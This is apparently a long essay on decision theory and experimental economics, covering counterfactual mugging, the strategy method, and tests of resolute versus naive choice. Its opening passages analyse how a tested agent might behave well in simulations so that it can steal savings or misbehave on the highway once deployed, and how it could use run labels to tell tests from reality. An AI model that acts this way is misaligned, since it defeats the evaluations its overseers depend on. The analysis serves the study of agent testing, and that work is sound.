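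With two simulations before the real run, the payoff becomes (1 − p)²(1 + 2p), which is highest when p is 0, so the agent never steals. Tewolde and colleagues call this a disciplining effect, in which even an agent that would prefer to misbehave has a reason to behave well most or all of the time. They distinguish it from screening, where the tests catch agents that misbehave. Discipline benefits the user, but an observer who wants to know what the agent would do without tests learns less as the number of tests goes up.

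A harmless-looking label can spoil the test. Suppose the two runs are numbered 1 and 2, and a coin toss decides which is the simulation. The agent knows its number but not whether its run is real. As in Dai's game, it does best by giving a different answer for each number. If it invests as number 1 and steals as number 2, it gets 3 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1.5, compared with 1.125 without a label. Whenever the simulated run is number 1, the user sees the agent invest and then hands the savings to a copy that steals them.

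Hiding a test from an agent, so that it cannot tell the test from reality, can give it a reason to randomise. An agent that remembers everything never needs to randomise in a problem where it is the only player, but *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* notes that an agent that forgets may have to. For example, the agent with the savings earns more by stealing a quarter of the time than by always investing or always stealing. When the agent randomises, the observer again gets a frequency.

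Testing an agent in several scenarios may not settle the question either. Tewolde and colleagues extend the problem to cases like a self-driving car tested in the city, on the highway and off-road. An agent might behave well in the city, even when it would gain by misbehaving there, to get a chance to misbehave on the highway. If the testers then removed highway driving from its duties, its behaviour in the city might change even though conditions there had stayed the same.

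### An agent that suspects it is the copy

The prize test has a weakness of its own. Suppose that after heads, Omega makes its forecast by running a copy of the agent and telling it that the coin landed tails. An agent that hears "tails" may be this copy. If it is, paying costs nothing real and causes the original to receive the prize. Say the agent gives this possibility a probability of s and cares about the original's money. Even by CDT's standards, it should pay if

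s × X > (1 − s) × $100

At the usual prize of $10,000, a 1 per cent probability of being the copy is just enough to make the agent pay. If the agent thinks it equally likely that it is the copy or the original, it pays whenever the prize is above $100, exactly as an updateless agent does, so varying the prize cannot distinguish the two agents.

Varying the number of copies might distinguish an updateless agent from one that pays because it suspects it is a copy. Suppose the agent knows that Omega runs two copies after heads and gives the prize only if both pay. An agent that thinks it is equally likely to be the original or either of the two copies, and expects the other copy to pay, will pay for any prize above $50. The updateless agent's threshold is still $100, because there is still only one prize and one toss. At a prize of $75, the first agent pays and the updateless agent refuses,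 because a policy of paying has an expected value of −$12.50.

This reason for paying depends on assumptions that an experimenter can remove. Omega has to tell the copy something false, although *Counterfactual Mugging* makes Omega absolutely honest. The copy also has to care about the original. If it cares only about itself and expects to stop running once it answers, the prize gives it no reason to pay.

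### When both branches happen

An experimenter could avoid lying to the copies by tossing a real coin for each of them and paying out real prizes. About half the copies would then see heads. But in the original problem, an agent that pays on tails does so for the sake of a heads branch that did not happen, whereas here that branch does happen, to another copy.

This gives some updateful agents a reason to pay. Suppose an EDT agent sees tails, knows that a copy of it has seen heads, and cares about that copy's money as much as its own. Paying is evidence that Omega expects copies of this agent to pay, and therefore evidence that the other copy has received $10,000. The agent can take this into account without ignoring anything it has observed. Using one toss for all the copies would avoid both the lie and the extra branch, but half the time the coin would land heads and no copy would have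 a choice to make.

A quantum coin raises the same difficulty with a single agent. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* explains that on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a measurement occurs. After the toss, one successor of the agent sees heads and another sees tails. *Notes on can you control the past* suggests that this is like being physically copied. A heavily biased coin still produces two successors, and the bias affects the degree to which the original agent becomes each one.

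Nesov's deterministic coin is meant to exclude this reason for paying by giving the same result in the overwhelming majority of worlds, by weight. Let h be the share of the weight held by worlds where the coin lands heads. For an EDT agent that cares about each world in proportion to its weight, paying is worth it if $10,000 × h is more than $100 × (1 − h), which is true when h is above about 1 per cent. Nesov's stipulation therefore works if heads has less than about 1 per cent of the weight.

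An updateless agent pays under Nesov's stipulation too, because before the toss it doesn't know which result nearly all the worlds will share. Copies could therefore help distinguish it from an EDT agent that accepts the many-worlds interpretation and cares about the other worlds. An experimenter could tell one copy that the coin is quantum and fair and another that it is deterministic, then ask both for $100 after tails. An updateless agent would pay in both cases, while the EDT agent would pay only when told the coin is quantum.

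An observer can walk between the rooms of two physical copies and compare their answers. Nobody can compare the two outcomes of a quantum toss this way, because anyone who looks at the result also has a successor in each branch. One successor sees the agent asked for $100, and the other sees whether it receives $10,000. They cannot communicate, and each sees exactly what they would have seen if the other branch did not exist.

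## Can an agent be asked in advance what it would do?

Experimenters can ask a person what she would do in a situation that never arises, though they cannot send a copy of her into it to find out. Economists do this with the strategy method, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1967. Participants state in advance what they would do at every decision point, and the experimenter carries out whichever answers apply.

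In the ultimatum game, for example, a proposer offers a responder a share of $10. If she accepts, they divide the money as he proposed, and if she rejects, neither gets anything. With whole-dollar offers from $0 to $10, the responder has 11 decision points and 2^11 = 2,048 possible policies. Suppose he offers $2 and she rejects it. An observer learns one of her answers, which leaves 1,024 possible policies. Under the strategy method, she says whether she would accept each of the 11 offers before she learns which one he has made, so the experimenter gets her whole policy. She has a reason to take every answer seriously, because any of them might determine what she is paid.

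The strategy method is most useful when live play rarely reaches the choice the experimenter wants to study. *The strategy versus the direct-response method* (Brandts and Charness, 2011) describes a game where the first player could take a fixed payment or let a second player decide. Only 5 of 66 first players let the second player decide, so live play would have produced five responses instead of the 66 that the strategy method produced.

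In Selten's original procedure, participants played the game live, then wrote a complete strategy, which they could discuss with the experimenters and revise. Selten wanted to learn how they reasoned as well as what they would do. Most experimenters now collect only the plan, which shows the policy but not the decision procedure behind it. For example, a responder who would reject anything under $3 may be following a norm, protecting her pride or trying to teach proposers a lesson.

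Asking people for their whole plans can also distinguish those who behave the same way. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019), in *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that participants mostly chose one of three simple strategies: always defect, the grim strategy described earlier, and tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. If everyone used one of these three and nobody made a mistake, an observer could never tell grim from tit-for-tat. Players using either strategy would always cooperate with each other, and against a player who always defects they would cooperate once and then always defect. The two strategies differ only when a partner defects and later cooperates again, because tit-for-tat then returns to cooperation and grim does not. Dal Bó and Fréchette also inferred people's strategies statistically from their round-by-round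 choices, with fairly good results. Any such method needs some histories in which a player departs from these patterns.

### Do people do what they said?

Brandts and Charness collected 29 comparisons between the strategy method and live play. Sixteen found no difference, four found a difference, and nine had mixed results. Many of these studies compared one group's plans with another group's actions, so matching averages do not show that each person would have kept to her plan.

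Punishment is the clearest exception. All five relevant studies found more punishment in live play than in stated plans, which would have a 1 in 32 chance if the method made no difference. In one of the five, penalties were nearly twice as heavy in live play. The table gives rates from the other four.

| What the other player did | Punished in live play | Planned to punish |
|---|---|---|
| Sent a deceptive message, then made an unfavourable choice | 56% | 28% |
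| Made an unfavourable choice without deception | 27% | 12% |
| Made a selfish choice that was cheap to punish | 42% | 0% |
| Proposed an unequal split in small ultimatum games | 44% | 30% |
| Offered 2 out of 10 in an ultimatum game | 100% | 61% |

This matters because punishments are often the off-path choices that keep a pattern of behaviour in place. A grim punisher or a retaliator may never have to act, and counting stated plans seems to underestimate how many such people there are. The mismatch is the reverse of the one in philosophers' examples of deterrence, where someone plans to retaliate and then sees no point in it. In these experiments the other player generally could not see the plan to punish, so it could not deter them. Anger is the obvious explanation for the extra punishment in live play, although Brandts and Charness found no clear overall difference between games that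 involve emotions and other games.

The number of conditional choices may matter too. All four studies that found a difference between plans and conduct used no more than two. Of the 16 comparisons with three or more, ten showed no difference and six had mixed results. Brandts and Charness draw only a cautious conclusion from this, but counterfactual mugging involves a single yes-or-no choice, so it belongs with the group where plans and conduct diverged more often.

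A few studies followed the same people from plan to action. In one, participants said whether they would buy insurance at each of seven levels of wealth, then learned from a random draw which level they had. Only two of 63 changed their minds. In a trust game, 12 of 80 responders changed their answer when the moment came, six becoming more generous and six less. Players departed from their stated plans more often when researchers had recommended a grim strategy (8 of 30 choices) than when they had not (3 of 31). Most of the departures came from players who had planned to defect but cooperated, so an observer who took those plans at face value would have overestimated the number of grim punishers. Letting people revise their plans may distort both the plans and the later choices, because people may take less care over a plan they can change, or be reluctant to change one they have stated.

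The study closest to Omega's coin used a solidarity game. Each of three participants had a two-thirds chance of winning money, and said before the draw how much she would give to any losers if she won. In another group, each participant first learned whether she herself had won, and only the winners decided what to give. The gifts were about the same. This result is encouraging for the strategy method but is weak evidence about updatelessness, because nobody's chance of winning or receiving a gift depended on what she planned to give. Updateful and updateless people who were equally generous would have given the same amounts under either method.

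In *Invariance of Equilibrium to the Strategy Method II*, Chen and Schonger point out that stated plans can mislead if a decision at one point affects how a person feels about what happens at another. The strategy method and live play may then not be strategically equivalent, as they are when people care only about the money. For example, a responder who is offered $5 might still enjoy having declared that she would reject $1, a declaration she would not have made in live play.

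Even the wording of a plan can change behaviour. In *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025) had 192 people play six centipede games. In each game, two players took turns to stop or continue over six stages, so each player had up to three decisions. Whoever stopped got the larger of two payoffs, and that payoff grew each time someone continued. Standard theory predicts that the first player will stop at once, because each player does better by stopping just before the other would.

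Everyone played every game in three ways. In live play, they decided whether to stop as each turn came. For a full plan, they chose "stop" or "continue" in advance for each of their three turns, which allows eight plans. For a shortened plan, they chose only which turn to stop at, if any, which allows four. Games ended later with shortened plans, at stage 4.00 on average, compared with 3.86 for both full plans and live play, counting games where nobody stopped as ending at stage 7. In standard theory, shortening the plan should make no difference, because it leaves out only choices that a player's own earlier decision to stop would make irrelevant. The full plan differed significantly from live play in only one of the six games.

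Hu and colleagues explain the delay with a model in which some players choose at random and more sophisticated players respond to them. A player choosing at random stops at her first turn half the time in live play, and also with full plans, because four of the eight begin with "stop". With shortened plans she stops at her first turn only a quarter of the time, which gives everyone else a reason to wait longer. The model gets the direction of the effect right, but the largest effects did not appear in the games where it predicts them. The live games always came last, so practice might explain some of the difference between live play and the shortened plans. Practice is less likely to explain the difference between the two kinds of plan, because the researchers alternated their order.

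### Giving people a reason to answer truthfully

A player asked for a full plan has to say what she would do at each of her turns, even if she plans to stop at the first and her later answers can't affect her payoff. More generally, people have little reason to answer carefully about a situation they are certain will not arise. Siniscalchi addresses this problem with a game between Ann and Bob. Ann can end the game by choosing Out. If she chooses In, she and Bob each pick B or S without seeing the other's choice.

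| What happens | Ann's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ann chooses Out | 2 | 2 |
| Ann chooses In, both pick B | 3 | 1 |
| Ann chooses In, both pick S | 1 | 3 |
| Ann chooses In, they pick differently | 0 | 0 |

In one equilibrium, Ann chooses Out because she expects Bob to pick S, which would leave her with a payoff of at most 1. Bob would pick S because he would expect Ann to pick it too. His choice works like a threat. In Siniscalchi's account, Ann's belief that Bob would pick S makes the threat effective, and Bob's belief about what Ann would pick after In makes it credible. An observer sees only that Ann chooses Out.

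Economists often measure a belief by offering a side bet. An experimenter could let Bob bet on what Ann will pick once she has chosen In, but she never chooses In. The experimenter could instead ask Bob at the start how likely Ann is to choose In and then S, and divide by the probability of In. Bob gives both a probability of zero, so the result is undefined. A bet made at the start and called off if Ann chooses Out doesn't reveal his belief either, because he is certain it will be called off and doesn't mind which side he takes.

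Ann's belief about Bob is hard to measure for a different reason. She thinks about his choice before she moves, so the experimenter can offer her a bet on it in time. But she knows she is about to choose Out, and Bob will then never choose, so nobody can settle the bet.

Removing Out, or sometimes forcing Ann to play In, would reveal the hidden choices but could also change them. If Ann gives up a guaranteed 2 to play In, Bob may infer that she is hoping for 3 and intends to pick B. Without the option of Out, he can't infer her intentions from her reaching the second part of the game, so he might expect S instead of B.

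Siniscalchi leaves the game largely intact and strengthens the definition of rationality. As mentioned earlier, the idea is that players treat every decision point as possible, even if arbitrarily unlikely. To make this exact, take a sequence of probability distributions p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on over what the others might do. Each must give a positive probability to the others' moves that could lead to each of the player's decision points, and the beliefs it implies at those points must come ever closer to the player's own. A plan s is structurally rational if there is such a sequence for which

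U(s, pₖ) ≥ U(t, pₖ) for every alternative plan t and every k

where U is the player's expected payoff. Suppose Bob gives In a tiny probability η and is sure that Ann would then pick S. He can have 1 point if she chooses In and S, or half a point if she chooses In at all. Betting on S is worth η and the alternative η/2. However small η is, the bet is better, and only at exactly zero does he become indifferent.

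The procedure that uses this idea has two phases:

1. Ann and Bob each report a complete plan and choose a side bet. Neither knows which of them the experimenter will select at random to play live.
2. The selected player plays against the experimenter, who follows the other player's reported plan. The selected player is free to depart from her own report.

The player the experimenter did not select gets a fixed payment. The selected player is equally likely to receive her payoff from the game, her winnings from the side bet, or a small bonus. She qualifies for the bonus only if nothing she did in live play contradicts her report.

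The experimenter follows the other player's reported plan, so the selected player faces the same choice as in the original game. The bonus gives her a reason to report what she will do. Side bets depend on reported plans, which the experimenter always sees, so Ann can win a bet on Bob's choice even if she chooses Out. Siniscalchi proves that structurally rational players will report plans consistent with their live play and bet according to their beliefs, provided they expect others' reports to match what those others would do in the original game.

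Ordinary sequential rationality is not enough, because it only requires players to respond well to surprises once they happen. Bob could be certain that Ann will report Out, and therefore take the half-point side of the bet, even though he is equally certain that she would pick S after In. The proof also cannot show whether real people take such remote possibilities seriously, and those who don't may answer carelessly.

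Even in theory, the bonus cannot test what Ann would choose between B and S if she reports Out and plays Out. Her own move rules out that choice, so she gets the bonus whatever she wrote about it. The experimenter can still learn what Bob thinks she would pick, which is all her answer means on Rubinstein's reading of strategies as beliefs. But when a predictor hides a choice, the agent has not ruled it out by an earlier move of its own, so a bonus could give the agent a reason to answer truthfully about it.

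### Asking before the coin lands

None of these studies involves Omega, so this analysis extends their ideas to counterfactual mugging. Suppose an experimenter explains the rules before the toss and asks the agent whether it will pay $100 if the coin lands tails. This changes Nesov's problem, in which the agent hears about the game only after the coin lands tails. The value of the answer depends on whether it binds the agent and whether Omega takes it into account.

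| The agent's answer | Updateful agent | Updateless agent |
|---|---|---|
| Binds, and Omega knows it | Says it will pay, and pays | Says it will pay, and pays |
| Doesn't bind, and Omega can't see it | Says it will refuse, if candid, and refuses | Says it will pay, if candid, and pays |
| Doesn't bind, and Omega relies on it alone | Says it will pay, then refuses | Says it will pay, then refuses |
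| Doesn't bind, and Omega relies on it but detects some false promises | Says it will pay, then refuses | Says it will pay, and pays |

If the answer binds, both the updateful and the updateless agent say they will pay. Neither has seen the coin, so both value paying at $4,950 and refusing at nothing. The experimenter then collects the $100 after tails, whatever the agent would prefer by then. This seriously limits the strategy method here, because the method asks people to choose a policy before they have observed anything, when even an updateful agent chooses as an updateless one would. In the ultimatum game this does no harm if the proposer cannot foresee the responder's answers, because the responder's answer to one offer then has no effect on what she gets from another. But Omega's payment after heads depends on what the agent would do after tails, so a binding plan no longer shows what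 an updateful agent would have done if asked for the money after tails.

Suppose instead that the answer is not binding and that Omega cannot see it, but forecasts by reading the agent's program. An updateful agent that knows itself expects to refuse, and will say so if it is honest. Its answer changes nothing, so it has no reason either to lie or to tell the truth. A bonus like Siniscalchi's could give it a reason to tell the truth. Say the agent gets $20 unless it acts against its answer. If it says it will refuse, it gets the $20 whichever way the coin lands. If it says it will pay and then refuses, it gets the $20 only after heads, which is worth $10 on average. An updateful agent therefore does best by saying that it will refuse, and the observer learns this even if the coin lands heads.

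The bonus has to be less than $100. With a larger one, an updateful agent could say it will pay and then do so to collect the bonus, so its answer would in effect bind it. Below that limit, the method does not need structural rationality, because the agent already gives tails a probability of one half. The method is harder to apply to the transparent boxes, because an agent that would take both is certain that a perfect predictor will leave box B empty. By ordinary calculation, it loses nothing by giving a false answer about what it would do if the box were full. The bonus works there only if the agent treats a full box as possible.

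Once Omega relies on the answer, an updateful agent has a strong reason to mislead it. If the agent says it will pay, it can get $10,000 after heads and still refuse to pay after tails. But if Omega relies only on the answer, neither agent has any reason to pay, so an updateless agent will also promise and then refuse. Before the toss, this is worth 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000, which is $50 more than promising and paying.

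The two agents behave differently if Omega can sometimes detect a false promise. Let d be the probability that it detects a false promise, and suppose it never doubts a true one. Promising and refusing is now worth $5,000 × (1 − d), so promising and paying is the better policy if d is above 1 per cent. In that case, after tails, an updateless agent keeps its promise, while an updateful agent breaks the same promise because it can no longer win the $10,000. After heads, both agents have made the same promise, so the observer must rely on Omega's response to distinguish them. If d is one half and the observer starts with even odds, a payout raises the probability that the agent would have kept its promise to only two-thirds.

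A bonus for consistency helps little here. With a $20 bonus, an updateful agent that makes a false promise loses $10 on average but gains an average of $5,000 × (1 − d), where d is the probability that Omega detects a false promise. The agent will therefore promise falsely unless Omega detects at least 99.8 per cent of false promises.

A kept promise does not prove updatelessness either. Someone who would feel worse about breaking her word than about losing $100 will pay after tails without considering the heads branch. The earlier test of varying the prize cannot distinguish her from an updateless agent. She knows she will keep any promise she makes, so she too promises only when the prize is above $100. To exclude her motive, the experimenter has to avoid asking for a promise.

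The strategy method can still be useful if the question comes after the toss. Once the coin has landed tails, an experimenter could ask a person whether she would pay at each of several possible prizes, then reveal the real prize and act on her answer for that prize. This would run the earlier prize test on one person instead of several copies, though the experimenter would still need a predictor who forecasts people well. Brandts and Charness provide some support for using stated answers this way, since they know of no case where a change in conditions affected people's plans but not their live choices.

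### A plan in a locked safe

British prime ministers write down an off-path choice. Each of the country's four nuclear-armed submarines carries an identical handwritten letter from the prime minister, locked in a safe inside another safe, telling the commander what to do if a nuclear attack has destroyed Britain and killed everyone in authority. According to Forces News, the letters are thought to give one of four instructions: retaliate, do not retaliate, use your own judgement, or place the submarine under American or Australian command if possible. Il Post's *Quattro lettere su cosa fare in caso di attacco nucleare* (2026) describes writing these "letters of last resort" as one of a new prime minister's least known but most important tasks.

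The government keeps the contents of the letters secret. The Ministry of Defence confirmed in 2015 that the letters exist, but Pashby (2026), in *Cabinet Office declines to share information it holds about PM’s nuke orders options*, reports that the Cabinet Office will not release its information about which orders a prime minister can give.

A potential attacker can hear the prime minister's public statements, which don't bind her, but cannot read the letter, which is binding if the commanders obey it. A prime minister who judges her acts by what they cause, and who thinks retaliation would serve no purpose once an attack had come, has no reason to order retaliation, because a secret letter cannot deter anyone. She may still want the world to expect it. An updateless prime minister with the same values might order retaliation if she thinks foreign governments judge leaders' characters well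 enough to foresee what such a leader would write.

The letter would therefore be better evidence than any speech, although a prime minister might also order retaliation because she wants revenge or thinks that justice requires it. If she leaves the decision to the four naval commanders, even the letter doesn't contain the off-path choice. Observers can't read the letters in any case, because officials destroy them unopened when a prime minister leaves office.

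## Do people's choices depend on branches that can no longer occur?

Experimenters can test whether branches that can no longer occur affect people's choices in general. Suppose a woman has just survived a gamble that could have left her with nothing, and now has to choose between £8 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of £14. Separability requires her to choose as she would have if there had been no gamble. She can't make this choice for the first time both with and without the gamble, so experimenters randomly assign people different histories. The groups are then alike on average, so if one takes the risky option clearly more often, its history is the likely reason.

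Observers rarely find such a clean comparison outside the laboratory. Contestants on the television show *Deal or No Deal* seem to take more or less risk depending on their luck earlier in the game. But lucky and unlucky contestants also have different prizes left to play for and receive different offers, so they don't face the same choice.

### One choice, three histories

Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2010), in *Are Bygones Bygones?*, ran the experiment with 377 people, mainly students at the University of Nottingham. Everyone who reached the final choice had the same two options, £8 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of £14. One group went straight to this choice. A second group first had to pick one of eight squares on a screen, knowing that six of them would end the task with no money. A third had to pick six of eight squares, one after another, knowing that one of the eight would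 end the task with no money. The second and third groups had the same one in four chance of reaching the final choice, since people in the third group reached it only if the losing square was one of the two they left unpicked.

| Risks before the choice | People who started | People who reached the choice | People who took the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 48 | 27 (56%) |
| One | 162 | 50 | 24 (48%) |
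| Six | 167 | 46 | 24 (52%) |

If history made no difference, chance alone would produce gaps at least this large about 70 per cent of the time.

There was good reason to expect a difference. Before she picks a square, a person in the one-risk group has a 20 per cent chance of £14 if she plans to gamble and a 25 per cent chance of £8 if she plans to play safe. Many people prefer £8 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of £14, but also prefer a 20 per cent chance of £14 to a 25 per cent chance of £8. This pattern, which economists call the common ratio effect, is inconsistent with expected utility. If winning nothing has a utility of 0 and winning £14 has a utility of 1, the utility of £8 must be above 0.8 for the first preference and below 0.8 for the second.

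On Machina's view, a person with these preferences keeps judging her options as they looked from the start, so she gambles if she survives. Prior risk should therefore increase risk-taking. The same change is predicted by a theory in which people measure gains against a reference point that adjusts slowly as events unfold. Research on mood suggests the opposite, because people in a good mood tend to avoid serious risks. Survivors may feel lucky and so choose not to gamble, especially after six narrow escapes. The results fit none of these predictions.

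One possible explanation is that the participants had ordinary expected-utility preferences, in which case Machina's argument would not apply to them. Cubitt and colleagues checked this with hypothetical questions after the main task. Given a choice between £18 for certain and a 75 per cent chance of £30, 54 per cent took the gamble. When the experimenters cut both chances to a fifth of their original values, 88 per cent chose the riskier option. Across two such pairs of questions, 55 per cent of participants departed from expected utility at least once, always in the direction of the common ratio effect.

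Alternatively, the effects of mood and of Machina's reasoning may have cancelled out. To look for traces of either, the experimenters asked people to explain their choices. Only four of the 144 people who had made a choice mentioned the past, including one who wrote "I was lucky enough to make the choice". The other reasons, such as wanting a sure thing or having nothing to lose, did not differ detectably between the groups. People may not know what influenced them, but their answers are some evidence against two strong, opposing effects.

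The experimenters also asked the 233 people who had lost to predict what they would have chosen. They left these predictions out of their analysis because people who had not faced the choice might not predict it accurately.

### Why each person had only one paid task

This design needs many participants, since 329 people had to start the risky versions to produce 96 choices. Giving everyone many tasks would have required fewer people, but Cubitt and colleagues had a reason to avoid each of the usual ways of paying participants for many tasks. If experimenters pay for every task, earlier winnings may change how people feel about later risks.

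More commonly, experimenters pay for one task, drawn at random at the end. Each task then belongs to a larger gamble, in which the draw might select some other task. Someone who respects separability can treat each task as if it were the only one, but someone who doesn't may let the other tasks influence her. The experimenter can't predict how without assuming something about separability, the principle under test.

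### What the shares leave open

We can learn little about any one person from a comparison between groups. About 56 per cent of people took the gamble with no prior risk, and 50 per cent took it after one or six risks. If these were the exact population shares, the proportion of people whose choice depends on the history could be anywhere from 6 to 94 per cent. At the low end, a few people gamble only when there has been no prior risk, and everyone else chooses the same way regardless. At the high end, the history changes nearly everyone's choice, but almost as many people gamble only after prior risk as gamble only without it.

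The groups were also small. Risk-taking was 6 percentage points lower after prior risk, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 23 points lower to 11 points higher. If everyone reasoned as Machina describes, risk-taking should have been about 35 points higher, judging by the hypothetical questions. This is strong evidence that people in general do not choose this way, but up to about a third of them might.

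The size of the prizes may matter too, but *Are Bygones Bygones?* used only one pair. *When Allais meets Ulysses* (2014) compared each participant's choices across several problems and found that violations of consequentialism, a principle closely related to separability, depended on the amounts at stake. More than a quarter of its participants satisfied the independence axiom, the part of expected utility theory that rules out the common ratio effect, but violated two principles about choice over time. So a person's preferences between simple gambles may not show how she will act when a gamble unfolds in stages.

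In an earlier experiment, *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect* (Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden, 1998) tested four principles that together rule out the common ratio effect. Only timing independence failed, which requires people to make the same choice whether they commit before a chance event or decide after it. This counts against resolute choice as a general description of people, since a resolute person does later whatever she would have committed to do.

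### Resolute, naive and sophisticated people

Someone with the common ratio preferences can expect to change her mind, and economists classify people by how they deal with this. Hey and Lotito (2007), in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, used problems like the following. She can either take a gamble that pays £31 with a 25 per cent chance and £1 otherwise, or enter a lottery. The lottery gives her a 25 per cent chance of reaching a second choice, between £30 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of £50, and otherwise pays nothing. At the start, her favourite plan is to enter the lottery and then try for the £50, but if she reaches the second choice, she will prefer the certain £30.

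- A resolute person enters and tries for the £50, as she planned.
- A naive person enters with the same plan but takes the £30 when the time comes.
- A sophisticated person foresees that she would take the £30, so she chooses the modest gamble at the start.

The naive person does worst. She enters and then takes the £30, which gives her a 25 per cent chance of £30 and otherwise nothing. The modest gamble would have given her £1 more in either case.

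A naive person and a resolute person behave the same way until the second choice, which three-quarters of entrants would normally never reach. Hey and Lotito therefore fixed the computer's random numbers so that participants did reach it, and admitted "to our shame" that this was deception. They did not ask people for their plans because binding and non-binding answers both have the drawbacks described earlier.

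Participants instead bid in groups of five for the right to play each problem, and the highest bidder paid the second-highest bid. A sophisticated person should bid less for the example above than a resolute or naive person with the same tastes, because she knows she won't carry out the best plan. Bids and choices together gave 24 observations for each of 50 people. Of these people, 25 were most likely naive, 20 resolute and 5 sophisticated. These labels are uncertain because people in experiments give different answers roughly 25 to 35 per cent of the time when asked the same question twice. Participants had 15 minutes to study and practise each set of four problems, which may have encouraged them to plan.

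### Dividing €40

Hey and Panaccione (2011), in *Dynamic decision making. What do people do?*, found that most people were resolute. In the experiment, detailed in the 2009 working paper *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, each of 71 participants divided €40 between Left and Right, knowing the chances of each. The computer then picked a side at random, and the participant lost whatever she had put on the other. She divided the remaining money between a new Left and Right, and the computer picked again. Everyone did this for 27 problems with different chances, and the experimenters paid for one of them.

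Hey and Panaccione added a myopic type, who makes the first division as if there were no second one. They assumed that participants had rank-dependent preferences, which can produce the common ratio effect. A person with such preferences distorts probabilities, and the weight she gives to an outcome depends on how it ranks among everything else that could happen. The formula for the distortion is

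w(p) = p^g / [p^g + (1 − p)^g]^(1/g)

where p is a probability and g is a number that differs from person to person. If g is 1, then w(p) = p and the person maximises expected utility.

The table uses Hey and Panaccione's calculations for a moderately risk-averse person whose g is 0.6. The computer has a 60 per cent chance of picking left at the first stage and an 80 per cent chance at the second, whichever side it picked first.

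| Type | Amount put on Left at the first stage | Share put on Left at the second stage, after Left | Share put on Left at the second stage, after Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | €20.00 | 69% | 69% |
| Naive | €28.88 | 69% | 69% |
| Sophisticated | €25.49 | 69% | 69% |
| Resolute | €28.88 | 81% | 50% |

At the second stage, the odds are the same after Left as after Right. Only the resolute person divides her money differently in the two cases, because she still weights each outcome according to its rank among the original four, including the two she can no longer get. She is therefore the only one who violates separability.

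In each problem, an observer sees what a participant does after Left or after Right, but never both. Hey and Panaccione therefore pooled each person's 54 divisions of money. For each type, they found the degree of risk aversion, the value of g and the amount of random error that best explained the person's choices, and then compared the fits. The resolute type fitted best for 39 people (55 per cent), the sophisticated type for 16 (23 per cent), and the naive or myopic type for the other 16.

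Many of these classifications are weak. For 35 of the 71 people, no type fitted significantly better than all the others at the 5 per cent level. The method classified 22 of the other 36 as resolute. In tests on simulated data, it nearly always identified resolute, naive and sophisticated people correctly, but it mistook 12 of 100 myopic people for resolute ones, which is too few errors to explain the result. However, the method would still give one of its four labels to someone using a rule of thumb that Hey and Panaccione did not consider.

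### When the chances are unknown

Later experiments looked at ambiguity, where people don't know the exact probabilities. Caferra, Hey and colleagues, in *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, repeated the €40 design, but participants estimated the chances from boxes of squares that kept switching between two colours. The researchers also gave expected-utility maximisers a separate category, which included 57 per cent of the 58 participants who were paid for their decisions. Of the same 58, 36 per cent were resolute, 5 per cent were myopic and 2 per cent were sophisticated. In an unpaid group of the same size, 24 per cent were resolute.

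Some of the model fits look unreliable. A resolute person who is almost indifferent to ambiguity behaves almost exactly like an expected-utility maximiser in this task, so the resolute model should never fit much worse than the expected-utility model. But for 18 of the 58 paid participants it fits worse, often by a wide margin, and its four parameter estimates are identical across these participants. This suggests that the fitting procedure got stuck, and the study may have missed some resolute people.

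*Dynamic Decision Making under Ambiguity* (2021) found nearly the opposite. Among people whose choices were sensitive to ambiguity, most were sophisticated, a few were naive and very few were resolute. Estimates of how many people are resolute therefore range from very few to a majority, even among experiments that use similar categories.

### Why the two kinds of experiment disagree

If most people are resolute, the participants in *Are Bygones Bygones?* should have gambled more after surviving a risk. The conflict is smaller if we count only the people Hey and Panaccione could confidently classify as resolute, who were 22 of their 71 participants, or 31 per cent. If 31 per cent of the participants in *Are Bygones Bygones?* had reasoned as Machina describes, risk-taking would have been about 11 points higher after prior risk, at the edge of the confidence interval. At the best-fit figure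 of 55 per cent, it would have been about 19 points higher, well outside the interval. This comparison is rough because it assumes that resolute people show the common ratio effect as often as others do and that the hypothetical questions measure its size correctly.

The tasks could account for some of the rest, because people may carry out plans more often when a task has made them plan. Participants in *Are Bygones Bygones?* had nothing to decide before the final choice, so they had little reason to form a plan. Hey and Panaccione's participants had to make a first division that depended on what they meant to do later, and the software made them wait 45 seconds before they could confirm it.

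Hey and Panaccione's method also assumes that a resolute person takes lost branches into account within each of the 27 problems but ignores the other 26. This assumption is in tension with their main finding. They paid for one problem chosen at random, so the whole session was a single large gamble when viewed from the start, and a thoroughly resolute person with rank-dependent preferences would plan all 27 problems together. People may well treat each problem separately, since planning 27 at once would be very hard, but the experiment can't confirm that they do.

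The direct comparison is the better evidence on whether prior risk changes what people do on average, at least for the prizes tested, because it does not depend on a theory of how participants weigh probabilities. Only the fitted models provide evidence about individuals, and that evidence is only as reliable as the models' assumptions about preferences and errors. Together, the experiments suggest that branches that can no longer occur influence some people some of the time, but they do not provide a reliable estimate of how many.

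### Why expected-utility maximisers have no visible type

As Hey and Lotito point out, it makes sense to ask whether someone is resolute, naive or sophisticated only if she doesn't maximise expected utility. For someone who does, the value of a plan splits by branch once she has made the first division, as it usually does when there is no predictor. The second division she planned therefore still looks best when she comes to make it, so she acts the same way whether she is resolute, naive or sophisticated. With the same risk aversion as the person in the table, she would put 94 per cent on Left at the second stage, whether the first stage came out Left or Right. Only a myopic person might act differently, and only at the first stage, because she ignores what she will be able to do at the second.

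This makes the figure of 55 per cent harder to interpret. For 36 of Hey and Panaccione's 71 participants, g was not significantly different from 1, so they may have been maximising expected utility. This group included 15 of the 39 people whom the resolute type fitted best, and they may have been classified as resolute only because of random error. The resolute type fitted 24 of the other 35 participants best.

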